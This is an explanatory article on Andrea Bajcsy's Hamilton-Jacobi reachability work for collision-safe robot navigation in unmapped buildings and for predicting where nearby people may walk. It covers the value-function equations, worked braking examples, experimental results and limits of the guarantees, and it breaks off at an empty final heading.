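# Andrea Bajcsy's use of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for safe navigation and human motion analysis

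## What Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, and what "safe" means in it

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability is a method from control theory for finding out which states a moving system can reach, or can stay out of, while something outside its control pushes on it. It involves solving a partial differential equation whose solution assigns a number to every state the system could be in. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists automatic aircraft landing, mid-air refuelling and the routing of many vehicles at once among the method's uses. For a robot, the question is usually which positions and speeds still allow it to avoid a collision, even if a wheel slips or the model of its motors is slightly wrong.

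Andrea Bajcsy received her doctorate from UC Berkeley in 2022 under Anca Dragan and Claire Tomlin, with the dissertation *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*. She is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Two papers from her Berkeley years apply HJ reachability to robots indoors. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) is about a robot that has no map of the building it drives through. Bajcsy and Somil Bansal contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Eli Bronstein, Varun Tolani and Tomlin. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019), which appeared at a robotics conference in 2020, is about a person walking near the robot. Bansal, Bajcsy and Ellis Ratner contributed equally to that paper, which they wrote with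 Dragan and Tomlin.

### From a yes-or-no question to a number

The method starts from a model of how the system moves. The state $x$ lists everything the model keeps track of, which for a small wheeled robot might be two coordinates, a heading and a speed. The control $u$ is what the robot chooses, such as its acceleration and turn rate. The disturbance $w$ covers whatever acts on the robot without anyone choosing it, including the mismatch between the model and the machine. A function $f$ then gives the rate of change of the state:

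$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, w)$$

Both inputs have limits, and the limits matter. Against a disturbance of unlimited strength no state would be safe.

Next, an engineer uses a function $l(x)$ to specify what the robot has to avoid. The function is positive in acceptable states, and the states where $l(x) \le 0$ form the unsafe set. For example, $l(x)$ can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside the obstacle.

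Whether the robot ends up in that set is a yes-or-no matter, and such questions are awkward to optimise. So the method scores each path by its worst moment, the smallest value of $l$ anywhere along it. A score above zero means the robot never entered the unsafe set. The value function $V$ gives each state the score that results from the best control and the worst disturbance:

$$V(\tau, x) = \min_{w}\, \max_{u}\, \min_{s \in [\tau, 0]} l(\xi(s))$$

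Here $\xi(s)$ is the state at time $s$ on the path that starts from $x$. Time runs from a negative value $\tau$ to 0, so a more negative $\tau$ means a longer look-ahead.

This is a game between two players, one choosing the robot's control and the other choosing the disturbance. The second player has an advantage because it sees the control at each instant and can respond to it, though it can't see future controls. The game includes this advantage because a guarantee has to cover every disturbance that could occur. Wind doesn't respond to the robot's control, but as Bansal and colleagues explain in their 2017 tutorial, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever control the robot picked.

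Nobody could compute $V$ by trying every control against every disturbance. Dynamic programming avoids the search with a simple observation. The score from the present state is either the margin right now or the score from wherever the next instant leads, whichever is smaller. For an infinitely short instant this becomes the equation that Bajcsy and colleagues solve, a "variational inequality":

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + H,\;\; l(x) - V(\tau,x) \right\} = 0, \qquad V(0,x) = l(x)$$

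$$H = \max_{u}\, \min_{w}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w)$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ measures how steeply the value rises in each direction of the state space. Its product with $f$ is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves, and $H$ is that rate under the control that raises it most and the disturbance that then lowers it most. Adding $\partial V / \partial \tau$ accounts for the shrinking look-ahead as time passes. The first term in the braces is therefore the total rate of change of the value along a path on which the control and disturbance both act optimally.

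The second term is the gap between the margin now and the worst margin on the path. It cannot be negative, because the present moment is part of the path. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains a neural network to predict only this gap. Since the gap is never negative, even a badly trained network cannot place a known obstacle inside the safe set.

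The smaller of the two terms equals zero only when at least one term is zero and neither is negative. Where $V$ is below $l$, the closest approach to danger is still to come, and the value stays constant until the robot gets there. Where $V$ equals $l$, the closest approach is now, and from then on the value can hold or rise. The condition $V(0,x) = l(x)$ covers the case with no time left, where the value is just the present margin. A solver starts from that condition and works backwards in time. Once a longer look-ahead no longer changes $V$, the solution holds for all future time.

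### The safe set and the safety controller

The states with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable set, from which some disturbance can drive the system into the unsafe set despite the best control. The remaining states, with $V > 0$, form the safe set.

The 2017 tutorial uses "set" for the states from which the system is in danger exactly at the end of the look-ahead, and "tube" for those from which it is in danger at any moment up to then. Bajcsy follows this usage in her dissertation, writing "tube" where the 2019 paper has "set". Only the tube is useful for avoiding collisions, because a robot can hit an obstacle during the look-ahead and be clear of it by the end.

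The value function also supplies the control that keeps the system out of trouble:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u}\, \min_{w}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w)$$

$u^*$ is the safety controller, and the robot usually doesn't need it. Inside the safe set any control is acceptable for the moment, so an ordinary planner can steer the robot, and $u^*$ takes over only at the edge. Control theorists call this arrangement least restrictive. It lets an engineer add a safety guarantee to a planner that has none, such as a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. Because a computed value function contains small numerical errors, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest switching slightly early, when the value is still slightly positive, instead of at zero.

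A value of zero or below does not always pick out exactly the unsafe states. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, including Tomlin, found that the standard theorem for this step lacked a condition. The obstacle has to include its own edge, and for each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce have to form a convex set, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points.

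Their counterexample is a system that moves steadily forward towards a single-point obstacle. The control can add any sideways speed from −1 to +1, while the disturbance can add only −1 or +1. The value is zero when the system starts in line with the obstacle, so the old theorem counts that start as unsafe. Yet the controller can always avoid the obstacle by applying no sideways speed until the disturbance has pushed the system to one side, as it must at some moment, and then pushing the same way at full strength.

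The error makes the result more cautious, so in avoidance problems a value above zero still implies safety. Hirsch and colleagues think practitioners have no immediate reason for concern. A disturbance that is added to the velocity and can take any value within fixed limits always meets the convexity condition.

### A vehicle driving at a wall

One case is simple enough to solve by hand. A vehicle drives straight at a wall, and its state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$ towards it. The distance shrinks at rate $v$, and the control $u$ changes the speed by at most $a$ in either direction. The margin is the distance, $l = d$. Full braking takes $v^2/(2a)$ metres, so the smallest distance on the best path is

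$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This $V$ solves the equation. Its slope is 1 with respect to $d$ and $-v/a$ with respect to $v$, so the value changes at the rate $-v - (v/a)u$. That rate is largest under full braking, $u = -a$, when it equals $-v + v = 0$. The first term in the braces is therefore zero, and the second, $v^2/(2a)$, is positive while the vehicle moves. The calculation also gives the safety controller, which brakes as hard as possible.

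Bajcsy and colleagues limited the acceleration of one of their robot models to 0.4 m/s². If such a vehicle is moving at, for example, 0.6 m/s, it needs 0.6²/(2 × 0.4) = 0.45 m to stop. At 0.50 m from the wall, its value is +0.05 and it is safe. At 0.40 m, its value is −0.05 and a crash is certain, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. At twice the speed, it would need four times the distance to stop, 1.80 m.

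Now suppose a disturbance, such as a slippery floor, can reduce braking by up to 0.1 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle brakes at 0.3 m/s², and its stopping distance grows to 0.36/0.6 = 0.60 m. The vehicle at 0.50 m, which was safe without the disturbance, now has a value of −0.10. Its value changed only because the assumption about the floor changed.

The result also depends on how far ahead the computation looks. Without the disturbance, the vehicle takes 1.5 seconds to stop and travels 0.40 m in the first second. A computation that looked only one second ahead would therefore classify a start at 0.42 m as safe, even though the vehicle would have 2 cm left after that second and need 5 cm to stop.

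### The forward question

The backward computation relies on a control that the robot can choose. A robot does not choose where a pedestrian goes, and for a pedestrian it makes more sense to ask the question in the other direction. The forward reachable set contains every state that a system could reach from its present state after a given time, under any control open to it. In the form that the 2020 human-motion paper by Bansal and colleagues uses, its equation is

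$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + \max_{u}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u) = 0, \qquad V(0,x) = l(x)$$

Time now runs forward from zero, and $l(x) \le 0$ marks the states where the system may start instead of the states to avoid. At each step the value falls as fast as any control allows, so the region with $V \le 0$ grows to include every state that some control can reach. For a person who walks at 1 m/s and can turn at will, this region is a disc whose radius grows by one metre every second.

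A state belongs to the backward reachable set if every control from that state leads to failure, and to the forward reachable set if at least one control reaches it. The forward set does not by itself show which states are safe, so a planner has to treat it as an area to avoid. This protects against anything the person might do but can leave the robot with hardly anywhere to go. The 2020 framework shrinks the area by adding the robot's belief about the person to the state.

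### Why the state has to stay small

Outside textbook cases like the wall, nobody has a formula for $V$. The usual solver lays a grid over the state space, stores one value per grid point and updates the values repeatedly, estimating each gradient from neighbouring points. With 100 points along each axis, each additional state variable multiplies memory and work by 100. Two variables need 10,000 grid points. Four need 100 million, which take 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes per value. Six need a trillion, or 8 terabytes for one copy of the value function. A coarser grid needs fewer points but reduces accuracy, and the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

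There are ways around this, but each has drawbacks. The 2017 tutorial describes splitting a system into smaller ones that share some variables, which made it possible to compute exact sets for models such as a ten-variable quadrotor. The result is exact only if the dynamics have the right structure. Otherwise it is an approximation, which can still err in the safe direction. Derajić replaced the grid with a tree search and a neural network and reached systems with 13 state variables, but this method produces a candidate safety function, not the exact solution that a guarantee would be based on.

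### What "safe" leaves out

"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. A state is safe if some control keeps the system out of a set that an engineer specified. Bajcsy stresses that safety is a hard constraint, which the robot may not trade for speed or fuel. But the guarantee depends on how well $f$, the limits on control and disturbance, and $l$ match reality. If the model of the vehicle at the wall has 0.4 m/s² of braking but the real floor allows only 0.3, then even with correct mathematics, a robot that starts to brake at 0.45 m hits the wall at 0.3 m/s.

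Widening the limits until they cover everything also works poorly, at least around people. Bajcsy's dissertation grants that assuming the worst case is sensible for wind acting on a plane. For a person, it means assuming they are doing their best to collide with the robot, which makes the robot far too cautious.

In the final chapter of the dissertation, Bajcsy asks what safety should mean when robots work closely with people. She gives an example from her own experiments with a robot arm that learned from physical corrections. During a household task, the arm kept misinterpreting her feedback and learned to carry coffee mugs at an angle, which spilled the coffee. Nothing collided, so an $l(x)$ that measures distance to obstacles would have stayed positive throughout. She wants notions of safety that also cover whether a robot has understood what people value, and whether it influences them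 badly while it pursues its own objective.

Her current research takes up that question. In October 2026 she received a Packard Fellowship, worth $985,834 over five years. In Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Bajcsy Awarded Packard Fellowship for Science and Engineering*, Kohlhaas (2026) reports Bajcsy's central hypothesis that nuanced safety behaviour can come only from "equally nuanced representations of the world". It also mentions the meaning of objects, physics that is hard to model, and privacy.

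The function $l$ can depend only on what the state contains, so the failures it can describe depend on how the state is represented. If the tilt of the mug is a state variable, an engineer can put a limit on it and apply the rest of the method as before, though the grid needs one more dimension. Without tilt in the state, no choice of $l$ will prevent the spill. For something like privacy, it is hard to say what the state variable would be.

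## Navigating a building the robot has not seen: the 2019 framework

The value function depends on $l(x)$, so computing it requires knowing where the obstacles are, which a robot entering an unfamiliar building doesn't know. Its camera or laser scanner covers part of a room at a time, and each new view changes $l$ and makes the last solution out of date. Bajcsy and colleagues treat anything the robot has not yet seen as an obstacle. Much of their 2019 paper is about making the computation fast enough to repeat as the robot drives.

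### The algorithm

When it starts, the robot needs some floor that it knows to be free, such as a disc around its starting position. From there it runs a loop:

1. Set $l(x)$ to the distance from the edge of the known free region, positive inside and negative outside. An unexplored corner and a solid wall enter the calculation in the same way.
2. Solve for $V$ until a longer look-ahead no longer changes it, which gives the safe set.
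3. Let the planner drive while the state is inside the safe set, and switch to the safety controller at the edge.
4. Add whatever free space the sensor reveals to the known free region.
5. After a chosen interval, return to step 1 with the larger region.

The framework guarantees that the robot never collides, because the safety controller keeps it inside the known free region for all future time, and that region contains no obstacles. This guarantee holds for any planner. The drawback is that the robot is cautious, especially early on, when most of the building is still unseen and the safe set is small.

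Step 5 can run late without risking a crash. In a building where nothing moves, the known free region only grows, so each safe set contains the one before it. A robot still using an old safe set only loses time, because it is confined to a smaller area than necessary and the safety controller interrupts the planner more often than it has to.

### Reusing the last solution

Solving from scratch at every update is slow, and mostly unnecessary, since a new view usually adds only a little free space. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore start the solver from the previous answer, which they call a warm start. If $V_{\text{last}}$ is the last converged value function and $l_t$ is the margin on the current map, the new computation begins with

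$$\tilde V_t(0,x) = \begin{cases} l_t(x) & \text{if the robot has newly seen that } x \text{ is free} \\ V_{\text{last}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary computation would start with $l_t$ everywhere. The paper proves in Lemma 1 that the warm-started value $\tilde V_t$ never exceeds the ordinary value $V_t$, so warm-starting can't make a dangerous state look safe.

The proof has two steps. First, the warm start is nowhere above $l_t$. A value never exceeds the present margin, so $V_{\text{last}}$ is at most the old margin. The old margin in turn is at most $l_t$, because the free region has grown and its edge has not come closer. Second, dynamic programming gives the value after a look-ahead of any length as

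$$\tilde V_t(\tau,x) = \min_{w}\,\max_{u}\,\min\Big\{ \min_{s\in[\tau,0]} l_t(\xi(s)),\;\; \tilde V_t(0,\xi(0)) \Big\}$$

The ordinary computation satisfies the same formula with $l_t(\xi(0))$ as the last term. Replacing that term with a smaller one cannot raise the minimum, whatever the control and the disturbance do, so $\tilde V_t(\tau,x) \le V_t(\tau,x)$ for every state and every look-ahead. The safe set from the warm start may therefore be smaller than the ordinary one, but never larger.

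A similar comparison gives a lower bound. The warm start is at least $V_{\text{last}}$ everywhere, and the margins have not shrunk, so the converged result is also at least $V_{\text{last}}$ everywhere. A robot inside the old safe set is therefore inside the new one when the switch happens.

The robot can safely wait for a new safe set, but it must not use one that the solver hasn't finished computing. Newly seen states start at $l_t$, which measures only distance and ignores the robot's speed. Suppose the braking vehicle from the previous section is moving at 0.6 m/s on newly seen floor, 0.40 m from the edge of the known region. The value of its state starts at +0.40, falls to +0.15 after half a second of look-ahead, and reaches the correct −0.05 only after 1.5 seconds. If the solver stopped halfway, the robot would treat this state as safe. Lemma 1 does not prevent this error, because it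 compares two computations with the same look-ahead, and both give values that are too high when the look-ahead is short.

The warm start still updates every grid point. The paper's second shortcut, the local update, updates only the points on a list, which starts with the newly seen points and their neighbours. The solver advances these by one small time step, drops every point whose value stayed the same, adds the neighbours of the points that remain, and repeats until the list is empty. The pseudocode drops a point only if its value did not change at all, while the text also allows dropping points whose values haven't changed "significantly". With a loose threshold, some newly seen points could be dropped before their values finish decreasing, which would leave those values slightly too high.

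### How fast it ran

The first simulations used a car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. It drove at 0.1 to 1 m/s, turned at up to 1 radian per second, and was subject to a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s in each direction. It could not stop, so it always needed room to turn to stay safe. The car started with data showing that the floor within 1.5 m was free, but with no data about an obstacle between it and a goal 6.5 m away.

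Bajcsy and colleagues tried two sensors, a LiDAR (laser scanner) that covered 3 m in all directions and a camera that covered a 60-degree wedge out to 20 m. They also tried two planners. One, a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), samples possible paths at random, and the other fits smooth curves called splines. The car reached the goal without a collision with every combination of sensor and planner. The safety controller stepped in more often with the camera, because its narrow view left more of the surroundings unknown.

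| Sensor and planner | Full solution | Warm start | Local update | States wrongly excluded by local update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, RRT | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.6 s | 0.52% |
| Camera, spline | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.51% |
| LiDAR, RRT | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.29% |
| LiDAR, spline | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s | 0.24% |

The times are averages per update, in MATLAB on a desktop computer without parallel code. In 46 seconds the car could have driven to the goal several times over, so the full solution was too slow to use here. An update that takes about one second is usable, and the paper notes that parallel code had made similar computations about 100 times faster. The faster updates lost little space, roughly 0.2 to 0.5% of states.

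### A planner that hits doors

A more realistic test used a learned planner that Bansal and Tolani had helped develop. Its neural network uses a camera image and a goal position to pick the next state to aim for. The planner works well in many unfamiliar rooms but sometimes causes collisions in narrow spaces.

Bajcsy and her colleagues ran the framework in three-dimensional scans of Stanford buildings, with speed as a fourth state variable. The robot had to go down a narrow hallway and through a door. On its own, the planner got through the hallway but then hit the door, which by that point filled most of the camera image. With the safety controller, the robot turned on the spot near the door until it had seen more of the room, then went through and reached the goal.

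They repeated the comparison on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot, in a cluttered room. Without the safety controller, the robot took a corner badly and drove into a chair. With it, the robot steered away from the chair, and the planner then took over again and finished the route.

For the hardware test, Bajcsy and colleagues mapped the room beforehand, because live mapping was slow and inaccurate, and gave the safety computation only the part of the map inside the camera's current view. The test therefore shows the algorithm working on a real robot with a limited view, but provides little evidence of how well it handles real sensor errors. Both comparisons are also single demonstrations. They show that the safety controller can prevent this planner from failing, but the paper gives no failure rates over repeated runs.

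### What the guarantee needs

The loop adds free space and never removes any, so it depends on static surroundings. If a person steps onto floor the robot has already seen, or someone closes a door, the map still marks that space as free and the robot may drive into it. A late update is also no longer guaranteed to be harmless, because the old safe set may now contain an obstacle.

The framework also needs perfect sensing within the sensor's range. A falsely reported obstacle is tolerable because it only shrinks the safe set. But if a camera misses a glass door, the robot treats the door as free space, and the safety controller will not avoid it.

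An exact state estimate matters because the robot looks up the value at its estimated state. If the braking vehicle is 0.40 m from a wall but overestimates that distance by 10 cm, it reads a value of +0.05 and leaves the planner in control, although a crash is already certain. Disturbances beyond the assumed bound cause the same kind of failure, as with the slippery floor in the previous section.

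The robot must start in a region that is actually free of obstacles and large enough for its motion. Without such a region, there is no safe set and the loop cannot begin. A robot that is moving straight ahead and can only brake needs more known free space in front of it than its stopping distance. Starting at rest makes this requirement easy to meet if the robot can stay at rest.

The last condition is that the numerical solution has converged and is accurate. The solver can produce errors if it stops too early, or because of the grid it uses. Bajcsy and her coauthors recommend a finer grid and a more accurate (third-order or higher) estimate of the gradient, both of which add computing time. Maps of real rooms also have ragged edges that cause problems for the solver, so they suggest first converting the map into a smooth distance function.

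### Safe, but perhaps stuck

Nothing in the guarantee says that the robot arrives. A robot that circles forever inside its starting disc satisfies it completely.

Hu, Siu and Chen (2026) argue in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* that when a backward reachable set serves purely as a hard filter on a separate planner, the two can work against each other. The filter may reject a move that the robot has to make to reach the goal, and the robot then deadlocks or oscillates. This could happen in the 2019 framework because the safety controller takes no account of the goal or the need to explore. In the doorway, turning away from danger happened to bring more of the room into view. Otherwise, the planner could have kept aiming for the door while the safety controller kept turning the robot away.

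Hu and colleagues instead put the safety information inside the planner, which searches a graph of possible states. Their search discards states in the backward reachable set before exploring them, and it uses a second value function to estimate the minimum time to the goal. That estimate depends on the robot's heading. In one example it rises from 5.8 to 7.9 seconds when the robot faces the other way, while an estimate based on straight-line distance stays at 4.2 seconds. But their method computes the backward reachable set for static obstacles offline from a known map, so it does not help in an unmapped building.

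### Learning the value function in advance

Derajić also puts the safe set inside the planner, but for unmapped surroundings. The first of the dissertation's five methods trains a neural network on thousands of solved reachability problems. As the robot drives, the network takes a map of the surrounding 6 by 6 metres and returns an approximate value function in about 2 milliseconds, compared with one to two seconds for a full solution. The planner repeatedly optimises a short stretch of motion and carries out its first step. Each stretch must end in a state the network classifies as safe.

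This planner ran on a delivery robot in ten obstacle layouts, using a network trained only in a simulated warehouse. When it looked half a second ahead, it succeeded in eight layouts, while the same planner with only distance constraints succeeded in none. With three seconds of look-ahead, they succeeded in nine and seven layouts, respectively. The smaller gap makes sense because a longer plan already covers the point where the robot would run out of room.

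The network is faster but loses the safety guarantee, because it can mistake unsafe states for safe ones as well as the reverse, whereas the shortcuts in the 2019 framework err only towards caution. For a car at constant speed, the network classified 1.6% of all states in the validation data as safe when the numerical solution classified them as unsafe. The gap-predicting networks from the previous section prevent such errors only inside known obstacles, not in the states from which a collision is unavoidable.

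Derajić also drops the rule that unseen space is an obstacle and instead assumes that the robot can still avoid any hidden obstacle once the sensor reveals it. A blind corner can violate that assumption. Because the network uses only the current local map, a new view can also shrink the safe set and leave the robot outside it, which cannot happen in the 2019 loop. Derajić acknowledges this in the dissertation and presents collision avoidance as an experimental result.

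Two of the other methods handle moving obstacles. One predicts their paths, assuming constant velocity in the experiments, and the other assumes a limit on how they can move. Collisions still occurred when pedestrians did not move at the predicted constant velocity.

### Reachability from camera images

In the 2019 tests, the planner worked from images, but the safety computation needed a geometric map. Bajcsy's later work also computes safety from images, so that it can cover failures that a map of obstacles doesn't show. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) start with a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. People label which images show failures, and a classifier trained on those labels replaces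 $l(x)$. A latent state can have hundreds of numbers, far too many for a grid, so they use reinforcement learning to approximate the value function from the world model's predictions.

They checked the result on a simulated car simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. The image-based value function misclassified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where the exact controller could avoid it.

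Nakamura and colleagues then had a robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately poor control policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the safety filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

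Their filter also needs a new value function for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one filter that accepts the constraint as an image while the robot is running.

A larger omission in the 2025 method was the disturbance. The method averages over the next states that the world model predicts, whereas classical reachability assumes the worst one. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) restores the disturbance as an adversary that can choose any next state that is plausible under the world model. Held-out data determine how broad the set of plausible states must be. Failures fell from 11.4% to 3.8% for a simulated car whose steering command reversed at random, from 21.8% to 2.1% when random pushes changed the car's position, and from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm.

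This restores a limited guarantee, weaker than the one in 2019. The set of plausible next states contains the actual next state with a chosen probability, 99% in the car experiments, but only if new runs come from the same conditions as the held-out data. The guarantee applies to the predictions, not to the value function built on them, which is still a learned approximation.

Conditions can change, so *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with the next observation and makes the filter more cautious when the two disagree. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out a different problem, which comes from the compression itself. A safe and an unsafe state can end up with the same latent state, and the filter must then stop the robot in both cases or in neither.

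## Predicting where a person may walk: the 2020 framework

The 2019 framework loses its guarantee if anything moves onto floor the robot has already seen, and indoors that is usually a person. To plan around a person, a robot needs to know which positions they could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds. The 2020 predictor from Bansal and colleagues handles one robot and one person in a mapped room, and assumes exact measurements of both positions.

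### Two older predictors

The cautious option is the full forward reachable set from the first section. In the experiments in Bajcsy's dissertation, the modelled person walks at about 0.6 m/s. By the end of a six-second plan, the set is a disc with a radius of 3.6 m, and the robot could avoid it only by leaving the test area.

The other option, the Bayesian predictor, relies on the fact that people usually walk towards something. The robot has a list of possible goals, such as a door and a chair, and for each goal a probability distribution over the headings a person might choose. Its belief $b$ gives each goal a probability. When the person takes action $u$ at position $x$, Bayes' rule updates the belief in each goal $\theta$:

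$$b_+(\theta) = \frac{p(u \mid x;\theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(u \mid x;\theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

The predictor then steps forward in time and adds up the probability of every way to reach each position. The robot avoids only the positions whose probability exceeds a small threshold.

This can go badly wrong if the person's real goal is missing from the list. Suppose that in the model, headings scatter around the goal's direction with a standard deviation of 45°, and the person steadily walks 45° to one side of it. One such step is unremarkable, but the model treats the deviation at each step as independent, so the average heading over 16 steps has a standard deviation of only 45°/√16, or about 11°. A steady 45° offset is then four standard deviations out, and the predictor assigns almost no probability to the place where the person will actually be. A wrong prior causes similar errors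 until enough observations have corrected it.

### The 2018 forerunner

Two years earlier, the Berkeley group had tried to make the Bayesian predictor's forecasts less certain when its model fitted badly. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used a standard model in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. The model predicts nearly the best action every time when $\beta$ is high and random motion when $\beta = 0$. Fisac and colleagues treated $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model, whereas researchers usually interpret it as the person's rationality. The robot maintained a probability distribution over about ten values of $\beta$. If someone swerved around a coffee spill missing from the robot's model,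 low values became more probable and the prediction spread out.

They replayed 48 walks by 16 people to a simulated quadcopter. When a spill blocked the person's path, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner. The robots with a fixed high or low $\beta$ came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal the robot didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

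The quadcopter rejected plans with more than a 1% chance of collision. To calculate this quickly, it used the risk at a plan's most dangerous moment rather than over the whole plan, which underestimates the risk. Bajcsy acknowledges in her dissertation that the method does not provide a strong safety certificate.

### Adding the belief to the state

Bansal and colleagues use the human model only to rule out very unlikely actions, and they treat all the remaining actions as equally possible. This replaces a probability distribution with a set of possible actions, which is what a reachability solver needs.

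The actions that are plausible later in the prediction depend on what the person has done in the meantime, which the belief summarizes. The simplest method would rule out actions once, using the current belief, and apply the same list throughout. The predicted person could then walk towards one goal for a second and turn towards the other as if that first second had never happened. Bajcsy compares this to a person who draws a new goal at random at every step.

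So the predictor includes the belief in the state. With two goals, the joint state is $z = (h_x, h_y, p_1)$, where $h_x$ and $h_y$ are the person's position and $p_1$ is the belief in goal one. The belief in goal two is $1 - p_1$, so the state has no separate variable for it.

A reachability solver also needs to know how fast each state variable changes, whereas a belief normally jumps at each observation. Bajcsy derives a continuous version. Suppose one observation arrives at a random moment in every interval of length $T$. In a very short time $dt$, an observation arrives with probability $dt/T$ and the belief becomes $b_+$. Otherwise the belief changes only because the person may have changed their mind, at a rate $k(b)$. Averaging the two cases and letting $dt$ shrink to zero gives

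$$\dot b(\theta) = \gamma\,\big(b_+(\theta) - b(\theta)\big) + k\big(b(\theta)\big), \qquad \gamma = 1/T$$

The observation rate $\gamma$ sets how quickly the belief responds to evidence. When $\gamma = 0$, the robot learns nothing, and when $\gamma$ is large, the belief moves almost immediately to its updated value. For a person with a fixed goal, $k$ is zero.

At each joint state, the predictor averages the action model over the goals and keeps the actions that reach the likelihood threshold $\delta$:

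$$p(u \mid z) = \sum_\theta p(u \mid x;\theta)\, b(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{U}(z) = \{u : p(u \mid z) \ge \delta\}$$

The forward equation from the first section then applies, with $z$ as the state and the maximum taken only over the actions in $\mathcal{U}(z)$. Its solution gives the belief-augmented forward reachable set, the pairs of position and belief that the person's permitted actions can produce. Collisions depend only on position, so the last step projects this set onto positions, keeping each position that appears with at least one belief. The planner avoids those positions at the corresponding times.

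The predicted set usually covers more floor than the Bayesian prediction because the set doesn't include probabilities. A path made up of many barely plausible turns counts as much as the most natural path.

The new predictor needs less computation than the Bayesian predictor if the person might change goals while walking. The Bayesian predictor must then track every possible sequence of goals, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Bajcsy found it impractical for predictions longer than 1.8 seconds. The computation for the belief-augmented set grows only linearly with the length of the prediction, but every extra goal adds a belief variable. Five goals would require six state variables, which is too many for a fine grid.

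### Two goals, worked through

Suppose goal one lies 45° to the person's left and goal two 45° to the right. The person's heading follows a Gaussian distribution centered on the direction of the true goal, with $\sigma = \pi/4$ (45°). The robot's belief in goal one is 0.8. The table gives probability densities per radian.

| Heading | Density if goal one is true | Density if goal two is true | Density under the belief | Belief in goal one after seeing this heading |
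|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards goal one | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Straight ahead | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Towards goal two | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

With $\delta = 0.2$, the predictor drops only the heading towards goal two. With $\delta = 0.1$, it keeps all three headings. The straight-ahead heading has a density of 0.31 whatever the prior, because both goals make it equally likely, so even a badly wrong belief can't remove it at either threshold.

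The predictor can also permit the heading towards goal two again later, which a fixed list of permitted actions would not allow. With $\delta = 0.2$, it at first permits headings up to about 29° to the right. If the predicted person veers that way, goal two becomes more credible, and once the belief in goal one falls below 0.70, walking directly towards goal two meets the threshold again. If $\gamma$ is one observation per second, the belief in goal one initially falls at about 0.28 per second.

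### A person who walks between the goals

Bansal and colleagues tested a case in which the person's goal was missing from the robot's model. The model included only two goals, but the person walked straight to a third, midway between them. In simulation, the Bayesian predictor concentrated its predictions on the two known goals, and the robot collided with the person. The belief-augmented set included the floor straight ahead of the person, and a robot using it changed course early and passed safely.

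They then demonstrated the scenario on a TurtleBot 2 with a human participant. A motion-capture system measured the person's position 200 times per second, and the robot tracked its own position from its wheels. With the new predictor, the robot again avoided the person and reached its goal without the long detour that the full forward reachable set required.

*A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), the journal version, became the basis of a dissertation chapter with broader comparisons. Bajcsy scored each predictor on accuracy and conservatism. Accuracy measured how often the person's true future positions stayed inside the prediction throughout. Conservatism measured the share of the full forward reachable set that the prediction filled. The full set scores 100% on both. The new predictor used $\delta = 0.02$, and both it and the Bayesian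 predictor assumed two goals and $\sigma = \pi/4$.

In the first comparison, simulated people walked to a known goal from seven starting positions at each of five levels of randomness, from perfectly direct to practically random. The new predictor stayed accurate throughout. Its predictions covered about 45% of the full set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian predictor's.

Bajcsy also simulated walks to seven unknown goals, and seven walks to a known goal around an obstacle missing from the robot's map. The more the person's path differed from the model's predictions, the more the Bayesian predictor's accuracy fell, while the new predictor's accuracy stayed higher. In one obstacle case, the detour looked like a walk to the wrong goal, so the belief in that goal rose sharply and the Bayesian prediction shifted with it. The belief-augmented set still contained the person's entire path.

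The comparisons therefore cover 49 simulated walks. They give good reason to expect fewer misses when the model is wrong, although this requires avoiding about twice as much floor. They can't show how often real people take actions that fall below the threshold.

### What the guarantee requires

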